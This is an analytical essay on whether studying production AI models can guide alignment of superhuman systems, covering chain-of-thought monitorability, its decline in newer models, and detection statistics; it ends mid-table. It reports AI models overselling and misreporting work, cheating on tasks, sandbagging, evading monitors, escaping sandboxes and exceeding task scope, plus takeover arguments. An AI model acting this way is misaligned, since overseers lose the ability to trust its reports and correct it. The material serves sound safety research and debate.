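Whether a model is smarter than its reviewers also depends on who the reviewers are. A model may do better than the contractors who usually rate its answers, while a specialist given a week could still find its mistakes. Developers of such a model can rely on human specialists to check its work, though this is slow and expensive.

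Barak's evidence that alignment is still improving depends on measurements. Windows on Theory acknowledges that current models are already quite aware of their situation, so it would be hard even to measure their alignment if they became schemers. His claim would be seriously weakened if later checks by experts or formal proofs showed that people and AI monitors had repeatedly approved dishonest work, and had done so more often as models became more capable. Studies of current models can address part of superalignment's question where such later checks exist, but they help much less where the work is never checked.

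### Help from better-aligned models

In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) write that to make sufficient progress on alignment, "we will need AIs to iterate alongside us". They want these systems to test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives. Pachocki later proposed that automated researchers also work on new theories and help build safety cases for more capable systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

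The Superalignment team had much the same plan in 2023, so supporters of either kind of research can accept this premise. The premise also assumes that humans or machines still have to do the later alignment research, so it counts against the idea that superalignment research is no longer needed.

OpenAI's agents already do a lot of its research work. According to Fortune (2026), the company said experiments per researcher reached their highest level in mid-August since tracking began in January 2025. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of the work researchers handed over. These figures cover research in general, so they don't show how much the agents have helped with alignment.

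Barak favours using AI in safety research but doubts that a superhuman AI safety researcher will arrive in time to solve the problem. In Windows on Theory, he argues that there will be no pause between the first expert AI researcher and the wide use of powerful agents, so companies will already be using AI where failures could do enormous harm by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists. He also expects safety to need many layers of protection, which take time to build, rather than one brilliant idea. His example is MD5, an algorithm for producing digital fingerprints of files. Its weaknesses were public knowledge in 1996 and practical attacks emerged in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020.

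An automated researcher could discover a good alignment method and face the same delay. Barak proposes spending a fixed and sufficiently large share of compute on safety throughout, instead of saving the work for later. The premise would fail more completely if people could not tell the automated researcher's sound proposals from its plausible bad ones, or if it sped up capability research so much that alignment fell further behind.

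### Necessary and sufficient

OpenAI says that empirical work is necessary. In a 2025 statement, it said that safe AGI "demands engaging with reality", including tests outside the laboratory. Pachocki goes further and says that, for now, the ability to test alignment techniques is arguably even more important than the techniques themselves. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and he thinks one is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI.

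In these statements, neither OpenAI nor its researchers claim that studying each generation of production models is enough to make superintelligence safe, and several of the statements suggest it isn't. OpenAI warns against assuming "alignment by default", lists scalable oversight among its research aims, and says its belief that greater intelligence can help align superintelligence is "not yet proven". Barak writes in Windows on Theory that alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes, and he expects researchers to need many more rounds of experiments.

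Even the OpenAI team closest to production models describes its work as a contribution to superalignment methods. The team's monitors run on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, and its job advertisement, *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, says it studies whether chains of thought are monitorable enough "to support scalable oversight".

OpenAI says on its alignment blog that empirical research can also inform decisions about whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches systems that can improve themselves. If fixes that worked on one generation of models stopped working on the next, developers would have evidence for slowing down before they had solved alignment.

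## Why might it fail to carry over?

Developers can learn from each generation of models only if they notice its failures and the lessons still apply to the next generation. Critics expect that, as models get more capable, failures will be harder to notice and lessons will be less likely to carry over. They also worry that developers fix failures too narrowly, and that commercial pressure determines which failures anyone looks for. Some of these objections apply equally to weak-to-strong experiments, so not all of them strengthen the case for superalignment research.

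### Failures that nobody recognises

A study of observed misbehaviour includes only misbehaviour that a person or a monitor could recognise. A clean result therefore gives limited reassurance, and the limit is easy to calculate.

Suppose a developer checks n conversations for one kind of failure. Each conversation has the same unknown chance p of containing it, independently of the others, and the monitor recognises a share r of the real failures. The chance that any one conversation produces a detection is then p·r. If the monitor finds nothing in all n conversations, the developer can ask how high p would have to be for that result to have had only a 5% chance of happening:

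(1 − p·r)ⁿ = 0.05

When p·r is small, the left side is very close to e to the power −n·p·r. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so n·p·r is about 3, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

p ≈ 3 / (n·r)

OpenAI's study of simulated deployment used n = 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. With that n, the bound is about 2.4 per million if the monitor recognises 95% of failures, and about 231 per million if it recognises 1%. At 1%, the developer would need about 124 million conversations to bring the bound back to 2.4 per million. If the monitor recognises no failures, there is no bound, however many conversations the developer checks.

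The example is only illustrative, because OpenAI did find failures in those conversations, and several conversations with one user are not independent. The larger difficulty is that nobody can measure r, the share of failures a monitor catches, without knowing about the failures it missed.

Williams and colleagues made a similar calculation for kinds of misalignment that nobody had listed before. Their audit found none in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies, which is consistent with no new kind occurring more than about 29 times per million. That figure assumes the audit would identify any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They state this assumption, but their only evidence for it is the calculator-hacking case. If the audit detected only one instance in a hundred and still needed ten to identify a new kind, the limit would be about 2,900 per million. They also point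 out that graders often depend on a model's reasoning to reveal deceptive or strategic behaviour, so r could fall from one model to the next even if the monitor stayed the same.

Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describes how this might look in practice. He had mostly used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often in long autonomous runs on tasks that are hard to check. The models oversold their work, skipped the difficult parts while claiming to have finished, and on very hard tasks quite often cheated without making it clear. In one project, Greenblatt asked a model to merge several runs' approaches to raising a score, one of which was blatant cheating. The model did not clearly flag this, although it said so immediately when he asked, and he wasted time on the combined version.

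Separate AI reviewers caught much of this, but some write-ups convinced them that a model had accomplished something it had not. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact type of cheating. Runs in which the model cheated looked better despite achieving less, so a reviewer's rating could be a poor guide to real progress. Greenblatt's impression is that models' ability to make their work look good is improving faster than their ability to do it, especially where the work is hard to check.

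These are one user's observations, not measured rates, and he says his unusual use probably brings out more of these problems than ordinary programming does. He suspects the problems arose because training rewarded work that looked successful on tasks the graders could not check well. He does not think the models have coherent misaligned goals or are sabotaging his work.

The best reply to the detection argument is that developers get more than one chance to notice a failure. A monitor may miss a flawed program that a user discovers a week later. Greenblatt's essay reports cheating by released models, which he discovered because he eventually looked closely or asked. If most failures are found within weeks, developers can use the late discoveries to estimate what their monitors miss. This helps much less with work that takes years to prove wrong, or with a system that has a reason to hide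 its failures.

Weak-to-strong experiments largely escape this objection because the researchers had the correct answers, but only by using tasks that people could already answer.

### When correction is no longer possible

Even a perfect monitor could cover only situations that have occurred. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, is concerned with one kind that developers cannot safely create. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he calls a context dangerous if the AI in it has a real option to go rogue and succeed, for instance by escaping its developers' control for good. Developers have to make the AI reject such options by training and testing it only in contexts without them, and if the AI fails to reject them, developers may not get to try again. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

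Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider this the fundamental difficulty of the field. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they use "Before" for the period when an AI cannot kill everyone or resist correction, and "After" for the period when it can. Developers have to align the AI Before, and the alignment has to hold After. They compare this with testing whether a co-worker would be a safe dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. He may behave well there because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, which they could not do once he commanded an army.

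A developer might try to get around this by convincing an AI that it has a chance to take over when it does not. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this would test only an AI weak enough to fool. Being told about a weapon also differs from building one and understanding it in detail. A very good theory of how the AI thinks might predict what it would do with a real opportunity, but nobody would have tested the theory in that situation. They compare such a theory to Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for everything people could observe at the time but would have failed for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The warning signs were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

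Carlsmith is less pessimistic and divides the problem into four parts. First, developers have to get the AI to follow instructions in safe contexts, and judge accurately whether it does. Second, they have to make sure it isn't pretending. Third, they have to find out what else might change once it has dangerous options. Fourth, they have to give it instructions that rule out using those options. He thinks writing the instructions is comparatively easy and making sure the AI isn't pretending is the hardest part, because a competent schemer would behave just like a safe AI.

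Production-linked studies can help a lot with the first part as long as people can judge the AI's work. Carlsmith thinks that once the AI is better than its overseers, judging its work accurately will probably require scalable oversight, unless researchers become much better at reading what goes on inside the model. He also expects safe tests to become scarcer. If an AI were persuasive enough, even a long conversation with a researcher could be dangerous.

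Carlsmith suggests that developers prepare for a situation they can't test by practising on similar changes. For example, a button might give a model more computing power, which would help it with nearly any task. Developers train the model not to press it, but can never test the model with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can still keep fans of three other teams out of the training and see whether the model leaves the button alone when it first meets them. If it does, and if it is not trying to mislead anyone, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans. Carlsmith accepts that a first real chance to seize power might be unlike every change developers could practise on, particularly if the AI becomes more capable at the same time. He thinks some uncertainty may be impossible to remove.

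He also argues that the standard is lower than it can seem, because an AI has to behave safely only in the dangerous contexts it will actually meet. A model that has learned to cheat on its tasks will not necessarily try to take over the world. People trust close friends who have never had the chance to harm them, and the engineers of the moon landing succeeded on a first attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that engineers with strong predictive theories sometimes succeed on a first attempt. They disagree with him mostly about how much theory is necessary and how far AI researchers are from having it.

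Another reply is that people count the evidence unevenly. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, complains that some people become much more worried when a model misbehaves but hardly less worried when models behave well. He argues that anyone who took Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as bad news should take its absence from later assistants as good news. He is right that good behaviour has to count for something, but how much depends on the kind of misalignment. Clumsily misaligned models would probably have caused more trouble by now. But a model that was scheming patiently would also behave well at this stage, so good behaviour is only weak evidence against that possibility.

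The line between Before and After may also be less sharp than the terms suggest. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* notes that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway because it expects more capable AIs to come later. People would then get a warning, but they still would not have seen how an AI behaves when it has a 95% chance.

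Developers could also cross the line in small steps, with each generation of AI aligning a slightly more capable successor, as *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests. They would need time to learn between steps, and they might not have it, judging by the statement Paul Christiano published on 9 September 2026, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He thinks AI could become able to do all AI research without people in several months to several years. Within six months of that, he writes, algorithms could improve more than they have in the nearly ten years since the transformer was invented. He expects this to produce superintelligence, and he expects such rapid progress to make alignment technically harder and the consequences of failure worse.

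Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He calls these figures subjective beliefs and does not claim to have derived them from a model. He does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined OpenAI because he thinks it could reduce the risk significantly, and he says that his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices in particular. He does not say which kind of alignment research OpenAI should do.

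The argument from a change of situation applies equally to weak-to-strong experiments. A large model that learns from a small model's labels has no more chance to escape correction than ChatGPT has, so a high score in that experiment also comes from Before. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should push AI as far as it can go, not that researchers should run different experiments. A Lawfare review of their book describes the central thesis as unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is or what will happen before the first superhuman system. Someone convinced by the argument has reason to want better theory or a halt to development, but much less reason to prefer one kind of safe experiment to another.

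### Fixing one failure at a time

When developers find a failure, they usually change something until it stops. Clearer wording may be enough to fix a failure caused by an ambiguous instruction. But if the model has a general tendency to make its work look successful, the fix may suppress one form of it and leave the rest. Carlsmith describes a "whack-a-mole" pattern, in which training away bad behaviour in one context keeps producing new problems in others. He thinks thorough adversarial testing should at least reveal this pattern.

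Greenblatt had a similar problem when he tried to stop Opus 4.5 from quitting large tasks early. He wrote instructions to work thoroughly, which the model often ignored. He added a checklist for it to complete before finishing, and then required it to call in a reviewer. When the reviewer found missing work, the model cited time constraints that did not exist. He then had the software prevent it from stopping until it had written a statement that everything was done, and it sometimes wrote the statement when work remained. His final arrangement mostly controlled the problem but made the work slower and more bloated. He changed only the prompts and the software around the model, so his experience is not direct evidence about what retraining would have done. But each fix addressed only the model's latest excuse for stopping early, not the underlying cause.

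Trying to fix a model's misbehaviour can also teach it to hide that misbehaviour, as happened when OpenAI penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat. In response, Carlsmith distinguishes between training a model on a detector's results and using the detector only to check the finished model. He thinks both can favour models that hide their scheming, but that training does so much more strongly and quickly.

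For example, suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, of which 80 misbehave visibly, 16 are sound and 4 hide their misbehaviour. If she uses the detector only to reject models, 20 remain, and the share that hide their misbehaviour rises from 4% to 20%. If she instead trains the 80 against the detector until it no longer flags them, and half become sound while half learn to hide their misbehaviour, all 100 models pass the check, but only 56 are sound and 44 hide their misbehaviour.

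Greenblatt is concerned about a slower version of the same process. In his essay for Redwood Research, he suggests that current training reinforces a good deal of cheating, which then carries over into real use. Companies prefer training methods that produce models that behave better in real use. Together, these pressures favour a model that games its training but does not show the habit afterwards. A schemer fits this description because it would game its training to avoid being changed, then behave well elsewhere to gain trust. Other kinds of model could fit too. Greenblatt mentions inoculation prompting as a possible remedy. Developers tell a model during training that an exploit is allowed, so that it does not learn to cheat in general.

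A developer who wants to fix the causes of a model's failures has a large advantage over a psychologist. Carlsmith points out that she can quickly and cheaply run the same model through a huge variety of situations, changing one detail at a time until she finds what triggers the behaviour. She can also repeat this after each change to the training. Models trained for real use suit this work because their failures are the ones she needs to explain. So the objection is much stronger against a company that just patches each incident than against one that uses incidents to look for causes.

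It also applies to some superalignment methods, since a strong model trained on an imperfect overseer's judgments can learn the overseer's mistakes, as the student models in the weak-to-strong experiments began to do.

### Which failures get studied

A company learns most readily about failures that hurt its business. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the customer complains and the company has a commercial reason to find out why. But the company may lose nothing when a model gives a subtly bad answer to a conceptual question on which experts disagree. Studies that start from product data will therefore tend to cover the first kind of failure better.

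Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that the problems he describes will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, and about a 45% chance that they will be almost completely gone. But he thinks similar misalignment will very likely persist where work is very difficult to check. He reasons that companies can fix much of the problem by collecting better data for commercially important tasks or by concentrating on goals that are easy to measure. Neither would help much with work that people cannot easily judge.

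Alignment research is often work of that kind, so Greenblatt's forecast bears on the hope that each generation of models will help align the next. He expects that people will soon have to hand most safety research to AI, probably in a hurry. If those systems do sloppy work that looks good, the research may be of little use and the people relying on it may not notice. He thinks that around the time AI research becomes fully automated, models are more likely to do such work than to cheat flagrantly or scheme. He also says the link between current misalignment and future alignment is complicated, and calls today's behaviour only "some evidence" about the future.

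Commercial pressure may also affect what companies report. Greenblatt found the two Anthropic models noticeably less aligned than he would have expected from the company's safety documents. He attributes part of the difference to his unusual tasks, and part to Anthropic relying too much on its own metrics and its staff's experience. He thinks commercial incentives might explain some of the rest but is unsure how misleading the documents were. In the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an AI company employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" praised the essay and objected to its mood, without disputing any particular claim.

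Companies have good commercial reasons to fix some of this, because a model that misreports its work is a bad product and a bad assistant for their own research. People outside the companies can also look for these problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitors and of agents misrepresenting their success, each in about 2% of sessions. Some agents claimed that a reviewer had approved their work when it had not. Christiano wants the rest of the world to judge all AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, which would require more evidence of this sort.

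The same pressures act on superalignment research inside a company. Leike said the Superalignment team struggled for compute, and a company could easily choose weak-to-strong tasks for their value to its products. The incentive argument mainly supports a division of labour. Greenblatt advises researchers who care about safety to leave ordinary faults in software engineering largely to the companies, and to work on making AI useful for conceptual research that is very hard to check.

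## Did monitoring keep up as the models grew more capable?

OpenAI's releases in 2026 tested part of the dispute. The company checks whether alignment holds outside training mainly by monitoring the chain of thought, which Pachocki calls its "primary bet". It committed to this approach from the release of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, when it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to protect it from supervision pressure in the long term. If lessons from one generation of models carry over to the next, monitoring should have kept working as the models improved, or researchers should at least have seen it weaken in time to respond.

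### The reassurance of March 2026

A model that can control what goes into its chain of thought could leave out anything a monitor would catch. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, measures how well models can control their reasoning. Measuring this directly would require a model that was already trying to evade a monitor, so the researchers used a simpler test of whether a model obeys a user's instructions about its reasoning. They built more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a question from an existing test with one instruction, such as to reason only in lowercase letters or to avoid a certain word. The score, called CoT controllability, is the share of chains of thought that comply, so a low score is good for monitoring.

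The scores were very low. Among the current frontier models they tested, the best complied 15.4% of the time and the worst 0.1%. Models often noticed that they were failing and carried on failing. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes GPT-5.2 trying to avoid the word "XOR", noticing that it had used it, and then using it four more times. The models did much better, between 37.8% and 69.3%, when the instructions concerned their final answers, so the difficulty was specific to the reasoning. (The Decoder gives a higher top score for reasoning, 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model that OpenAI may not have counted as current.)

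The trends looked favourable too. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer, and in one small open model, reinforcement learning cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised controllability by at most four percentage points. Larger models had somewhat more control, but the effect diminished with size.

OpenAI concluded that models' ability to control their chains of thought was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said nobody knew why controllability scores were low or whether they would stay low. It therefore promised to report the score in the system cards of future frontier models as an early warning, beginning with GPT-5.4 Thinking. That model controlled 0.3% of its chains of thought when they were 10,000 characters long.

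### GPT-6 Astra

The warning came within six months, in OpenAI's September system card for GPT-6 Astra, which compares three models on chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%, figures that Financial Express also reports. The rate therefore rose about 36-fold from GPT-5.5 to Astra at the same length. These figures can't be compared with the 0.3% for GPT-5.4, because control is harder over longer texts.

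This comes close to the sudden break between generations that would count most against gradual learning. But Sol's score was already more than nine times that of GPT-5.5, so anyone following the measure had one generation's notice. The March experiments were less useful as a warning, because they found that reinforcement learning reduced control in a small open model, and nothing in that result suggested that OpenAI's next models would move so far in the opposite direction.

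Controllability is only a proxy for monitorability, so the system card also reports direct measurements of monitorability. OpenAI compared monitors given only the reasoning, only the actions, or both, which is the kind it uses in practice. Even when nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything, its chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models, though monitorability stayed almost perfect on some tests. Monitorability fell further when researchers told Astra to evade monitoring. Monitors that could also see the actions remained much more reliable than those that saw only the reasoning.

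OpenAI gave Astra extra mathematics problems to solve secretly alongside its main task, and a monitor that had access to everything detected this every time. OpenAI infers that Astra probably cannot disguise reasoning that it needs as ordinary text about something else. The old argument that hard problems force a model to use its written reasoning as working memory therefore still seems to hold, and the risk may be largely confined to misconduct that needs little reasoning. But the risk could be wider, because a harmful plan may require a lot of written reasoning that looks harmless on its own, and the monitor in this test was looking specifically for unrelated mathematics.

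The finding on sandbagging is more worrying. After instructing Astra to underperform deliberately, OpenAI concluded that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A model that underperforms takes no destructive action for a monitor to notice. Developers also use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so undetected sandbagging could lead them to choose inadequate ones.

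### Why the reasoning reveals less

Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. First, models now talk to people, use tools and work with other AI systems while they reason. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the line between them and the reasoning that developers want to leave unsupervised. Second, models have become better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

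The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how much models can do without written reasoning by giving them mathematics problems to answer directly. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had reached problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. The system card includes a warning from AISI that Astra may have seen similar problems in training, which would inflate such an estimate.

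If the estimate is roughly right, it matters more than the controllability score. Pachocki describes chain-of-thought monitoring as a way to observe the capability a model gains from reasoning in words. It was never expected to expose tendencies that don't depend on those words. As a model becomes able to do more without writing anything, the method covers a smaller share of its behaviour, even if everything it writes is honest.

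Architecture could have the same effect. With recurrent depth, a model sends information through some of its layers repeatedly before it writes the next token, so it can take more successive steps without writing them down. OpenAI says that Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth and that this has had minimal effect on monitorability. It attributes the decline mainly to greater capability and says that direct training pressure on the chain of thought did not cause it. Some outside observers think the decline is too large for capability alone to explain.

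OpenAI examined the causes of changes in monitorability in its November study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* The cause matters because a developer can choose not to use recurrent depth but cannot forgo the gains from better pretraining without losing capability.

OpenAI acknowledges that the study's two proxies for monitorability are imperfect. These are a model's capability without a chain of thought and its control over one. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and avoiding a word on request takes less skill than concealing a plan. Neither proxy measures the mixing of reasoning with communication that Pachocki describes. With Astra, both proxies worsened and so did monitorability measured directly, which is some reason to take them seriously. But a developer who relied on one proxy alone could easily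 repeat the mistake of reading too much into the March scores.

In December, AISI concluded that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had anticipated (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). Pachocki had already written in September that he expected AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring."

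### Better behaved or harder to catch

Weaker monitoring would be less alarming if the models needed less of it. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes a seesaw in which models may be becoming safer while also becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's evidence that its models are becoming safer includes Astra's clean record on the test OpenAI built after its agents attacked Hugging Face, Astra's stronger resistance to users who try to talk it out of its rules, and a simulation in which Astra received about 53% fewer serious flags than Sol.

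The number of flags, however, reflects both how often a model misbehaves, p, and the share of misbehaviour that the monitor recognises, r. Leaving false alarms aside, Astra's true rate compared with Sol's is

p(Astra) / p(Sol) = 0.47 × r(Sol) / r(Astra)

Suppose the monitor recognised 90% of Sol's misbehaviour. If it also recognised 90% of Astra's, Astra misbehaved 53% less often than Sol. If it recognised only 70% of Astra's, the real improvement was about 40%. The improvement would disappear only if the monitor recognised about 42% or less of Astra's misbehaviour. A moderate loss of monitorability would therefore make the improvement look larger than it was, but some improvement would remain. OpenAI would need to know both recognition rates to calculate the size of the exaggeration.

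By contrast, AISI's own tests of Astra's behaviour suggest that the chain of thought is still useful for monitoring. In simulated security tasks with safeguards removed, Astra completed an attack on software suppliers outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol, Financial Express reports. With clearer instructions that anything not listed was off limits, the number fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Astra often acknowledged the limits in its reasoning before crossing them, so a monitor reading that reasoning would have had some evidence to use. Astra also sometimes recognised that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not match what it would do on real systems.

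The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 had already shown that trained values can carry over unevenly to new situations. Pachocki writes that the OpenAI agents did not try to manipulate people into giving them access, but still went beyond their assigned task in ways that conflicted with the intent behind values they had learned elsewhere. He treats this as a weakness of rewarding good behaviour during training, which works well on average but depends on the range of situations the training covered. A developer that cannot count on values to generalise needs monitoring most in unfamiliar situations, where it also has the least experience of how well its monitors work.

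Monitoring has shown little sign of recovery since Astra. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an AISI test in which a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, monitored GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's rule violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought.

OpenAI had found the opposite in December 2025, when access to the reasoning helped monitors in almost every setting. One possible explanation for the newer result is that the reasoning contained plausible excuses for actions the monitor would otherwise have questioned. Another is that two models from the same family share blind spots. OpenAI's system card does not explain the result or give the number of cases, so the result is not enough to show that reading the chain of thought generally makes monitoring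 worse. Exame cites tests, presented at a machine learning conference, in which reading the chain of thought revealed problems that the actions alone did not. AISI could not fully check whether shared blind spots were the cause, because OpenAI had temporarily required it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

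### Two readings of the same year

Critics of relying on production models have a strong case here. They expected evidence from one generation of models to lose its value in the next, and monitoring, OpenAI's most important tool for studying its models, weakened as those models improved. It weakened for several reasons at once, so fixing one of them may not restore it. Experts had anticipated this. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with people at AI companies, in government and elsewhere to assess how oversight might deteriorate, and AISI's later measurements largely confirmed their concerns.

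Defenders can answer that researchers discovered monitoring was failing without having to wait for a disaster. OpenAI chose the controllability score as an early warning, published it for each new frontier model and reported the decline itself. The test is also easier to score than many safety tests, because a simple program can check whether a forbidden word appears in a chain of thought, and people don't have to understand difficult work. However, the results would be misleading if a model concealed how much control it had, and OpenAI's findings about sandbagging make that possibility harder to dismiss.

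It is less clear whether the warning changed decisions. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August while it secured its research environments and expanded monitoring, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI later stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training reached the internet in September. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting accurately what it had done.

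Studies of production models contributed to some of this, since internal tests exposed GPT-6.1 Astra's faults before the public could use it. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) ties the August pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the fall in monitorability, which it described in the model's system card. The company explained there that, for a public release of this kind, it relies mainly on the model being aligned and treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

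OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and has introduced safety cases. If a future model failed such a review because nobody could monitor it well enough, that would be much stronger evidence for the defenders than anything that happened in 2026.

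### Looking inside the network

The main alternative to reading what a model writes is activation monitoring. It uses a small classifier, often called a probe, to estimate from the network's internal activity whether something concerning is happening. It does not depend on the model stating its intentions, so it could in principle still work when the model does not write out its reasoning.

OpenAI was using such classifiers by August 2026. According to Help Net Security, the classifiers checked activity at every token a model produced and passed possible problems to automated investigators, which examined the model's actions and any available reasoning. The whole monitoring system added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

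The probes have a more limited role in the arrangement OpenAI described in October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reports that they serve as a first screen, tuned to catch as much as possible even if that causes false alarms. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, skip that screen and go directly to a reviewer model, which reads the reasoning and the tool use. So where OpenAI's most capable models do much of their work, its monitoring still starts with the kind of evidence that has become less informative.

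OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes have cleared to further review, which helps to estimate how many failures the probes miss. If reviewers found 3 real problems in that sample, OpenAI could estimate that the probes had let through about 60 in total. The estimate includes only problems that the reviewers recognise, so it leaves out any that both the probes and the reviewers would miss.

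OpenAI has published two results for the system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with the new monitoring in place, the alert came more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face. In the September incident, which unlike July's had not informed the design, the system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The September result is the better evidence because it came from a live training run. In both cases, though, agents had left their permitted environment, which leaves traces outside the model. The results don't separate the probes' contribution from that of the other layers, or test whether the system could detect a model that stayed in its permitted environment and quietly did bad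 work.

Monitoring actions alone would not fill the gap either. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of escape attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alert from a monitor that saw only the model's actions. The figure for earlier models was below 15%, 凤凰网 reports. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

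### Training models to be easier to monitor

Developers could also try to make the chain of thought as revealing as it used to be. OpenAI is examining whether it can reverse the rise in controllability in future training runs, and whether it can reward models for being monitorable without teaching them to hide things. It encountered that risk when it penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat.

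Asking a model to be easier to monitor does not seem to be enough. In one of the system card's tests, a prompt telling Astra to be more monitorable brought no improvement, though a prompt telling it to be less monitorable did make it harder to monitor. Training might work better than prompting, but the gains that Xiong and colleagues measured in small open models may mean only that those models mentioned hints more often. For some work, developers can still use a smaller model that reasons for longer.

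Pachocki would combine the two approaches by training monitors that have direct access to a network's internals. One example he cites is OpenAI's work on confessions, in which a model reports on its own conduct. He considers the difficulties "not necessarily insurmountable". The Astra system card acknowledges "real uncertainty" about whether such efforts will preserve confidence in monitoring as models improve. In the meantime, he wants developers to scale only as far as their confidence in safety justifies, under standards that governments or outside auditors would enforce.

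## Can studies of production models test oversight by a weaker party?

A developer that wants to scale only as far as its confidence in safety allows needs to know how well its oversight works. Production-linked studies examine real work, but researchers usually can't tell what the overseer missed. Researchers do know the correct answers in weak-to-strong experiments, but these mostly use test questions. A single study could avoid both problems by having a weaker party judge a production model's real work, then comparing those judgments with facts the weaker party did not have.

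### What a combined study needs

Such a study has to meet four conditions:

1. A real task. The system does work that somebody wants done, with the tools and time it would normally have.
2. A measured capability gap. The researchers test the overseer and the system on the same kind of task and report how far apart they are.
3. Hidden ground truth. The researchers know, or will later learn, which work was faulty, and the overseer judges the work without that knowledge.
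4. A widening gap. The researchers repeat the test with weaker overseers or stronger systems and see how quickly oversight gets worse.

Researchers need to measure the capability gap between the overseer and the system, because otherwise good results may only mean that the overseer was as able as the system. They also need the ground truth to count the overseer's misses. Testing across progressively wider gaps matters most to the dispute over superalignment, because the trend gives researchers some basis for predicting what happens at a gap they cannot yet create.

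Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI critic helps its engineers judge code written by its coding agent. It takes 1,000 changes that the agent wrote a year ago and that the company has used since. Crashes, bug fixes and security reports have exposed many of the faults. Specialists also spend several days checking a random sample of the changes that seem sound, to estimate how many faults remain undiscovered.

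Engineers who have never seen the code then review each change as the agent first submitted it. The researchers randomly assign each engineer to work alone or with the critic, and give both groups the same time. Neither the engineers nor the critic has access to what happened to the code later. The critic's training data must also end before the fixes were made, or the critic may have memorized them. To measure the gap, the researchers give the engineers and the agent the same programming tasks and compare how many each completes. They then repeat the study with code from more capable agents.

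The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Agent | Faulty changes per 1,000 | Caught by engineers alone | Caught with the critic | Missed with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 100 | 50% | 70% | 30 |
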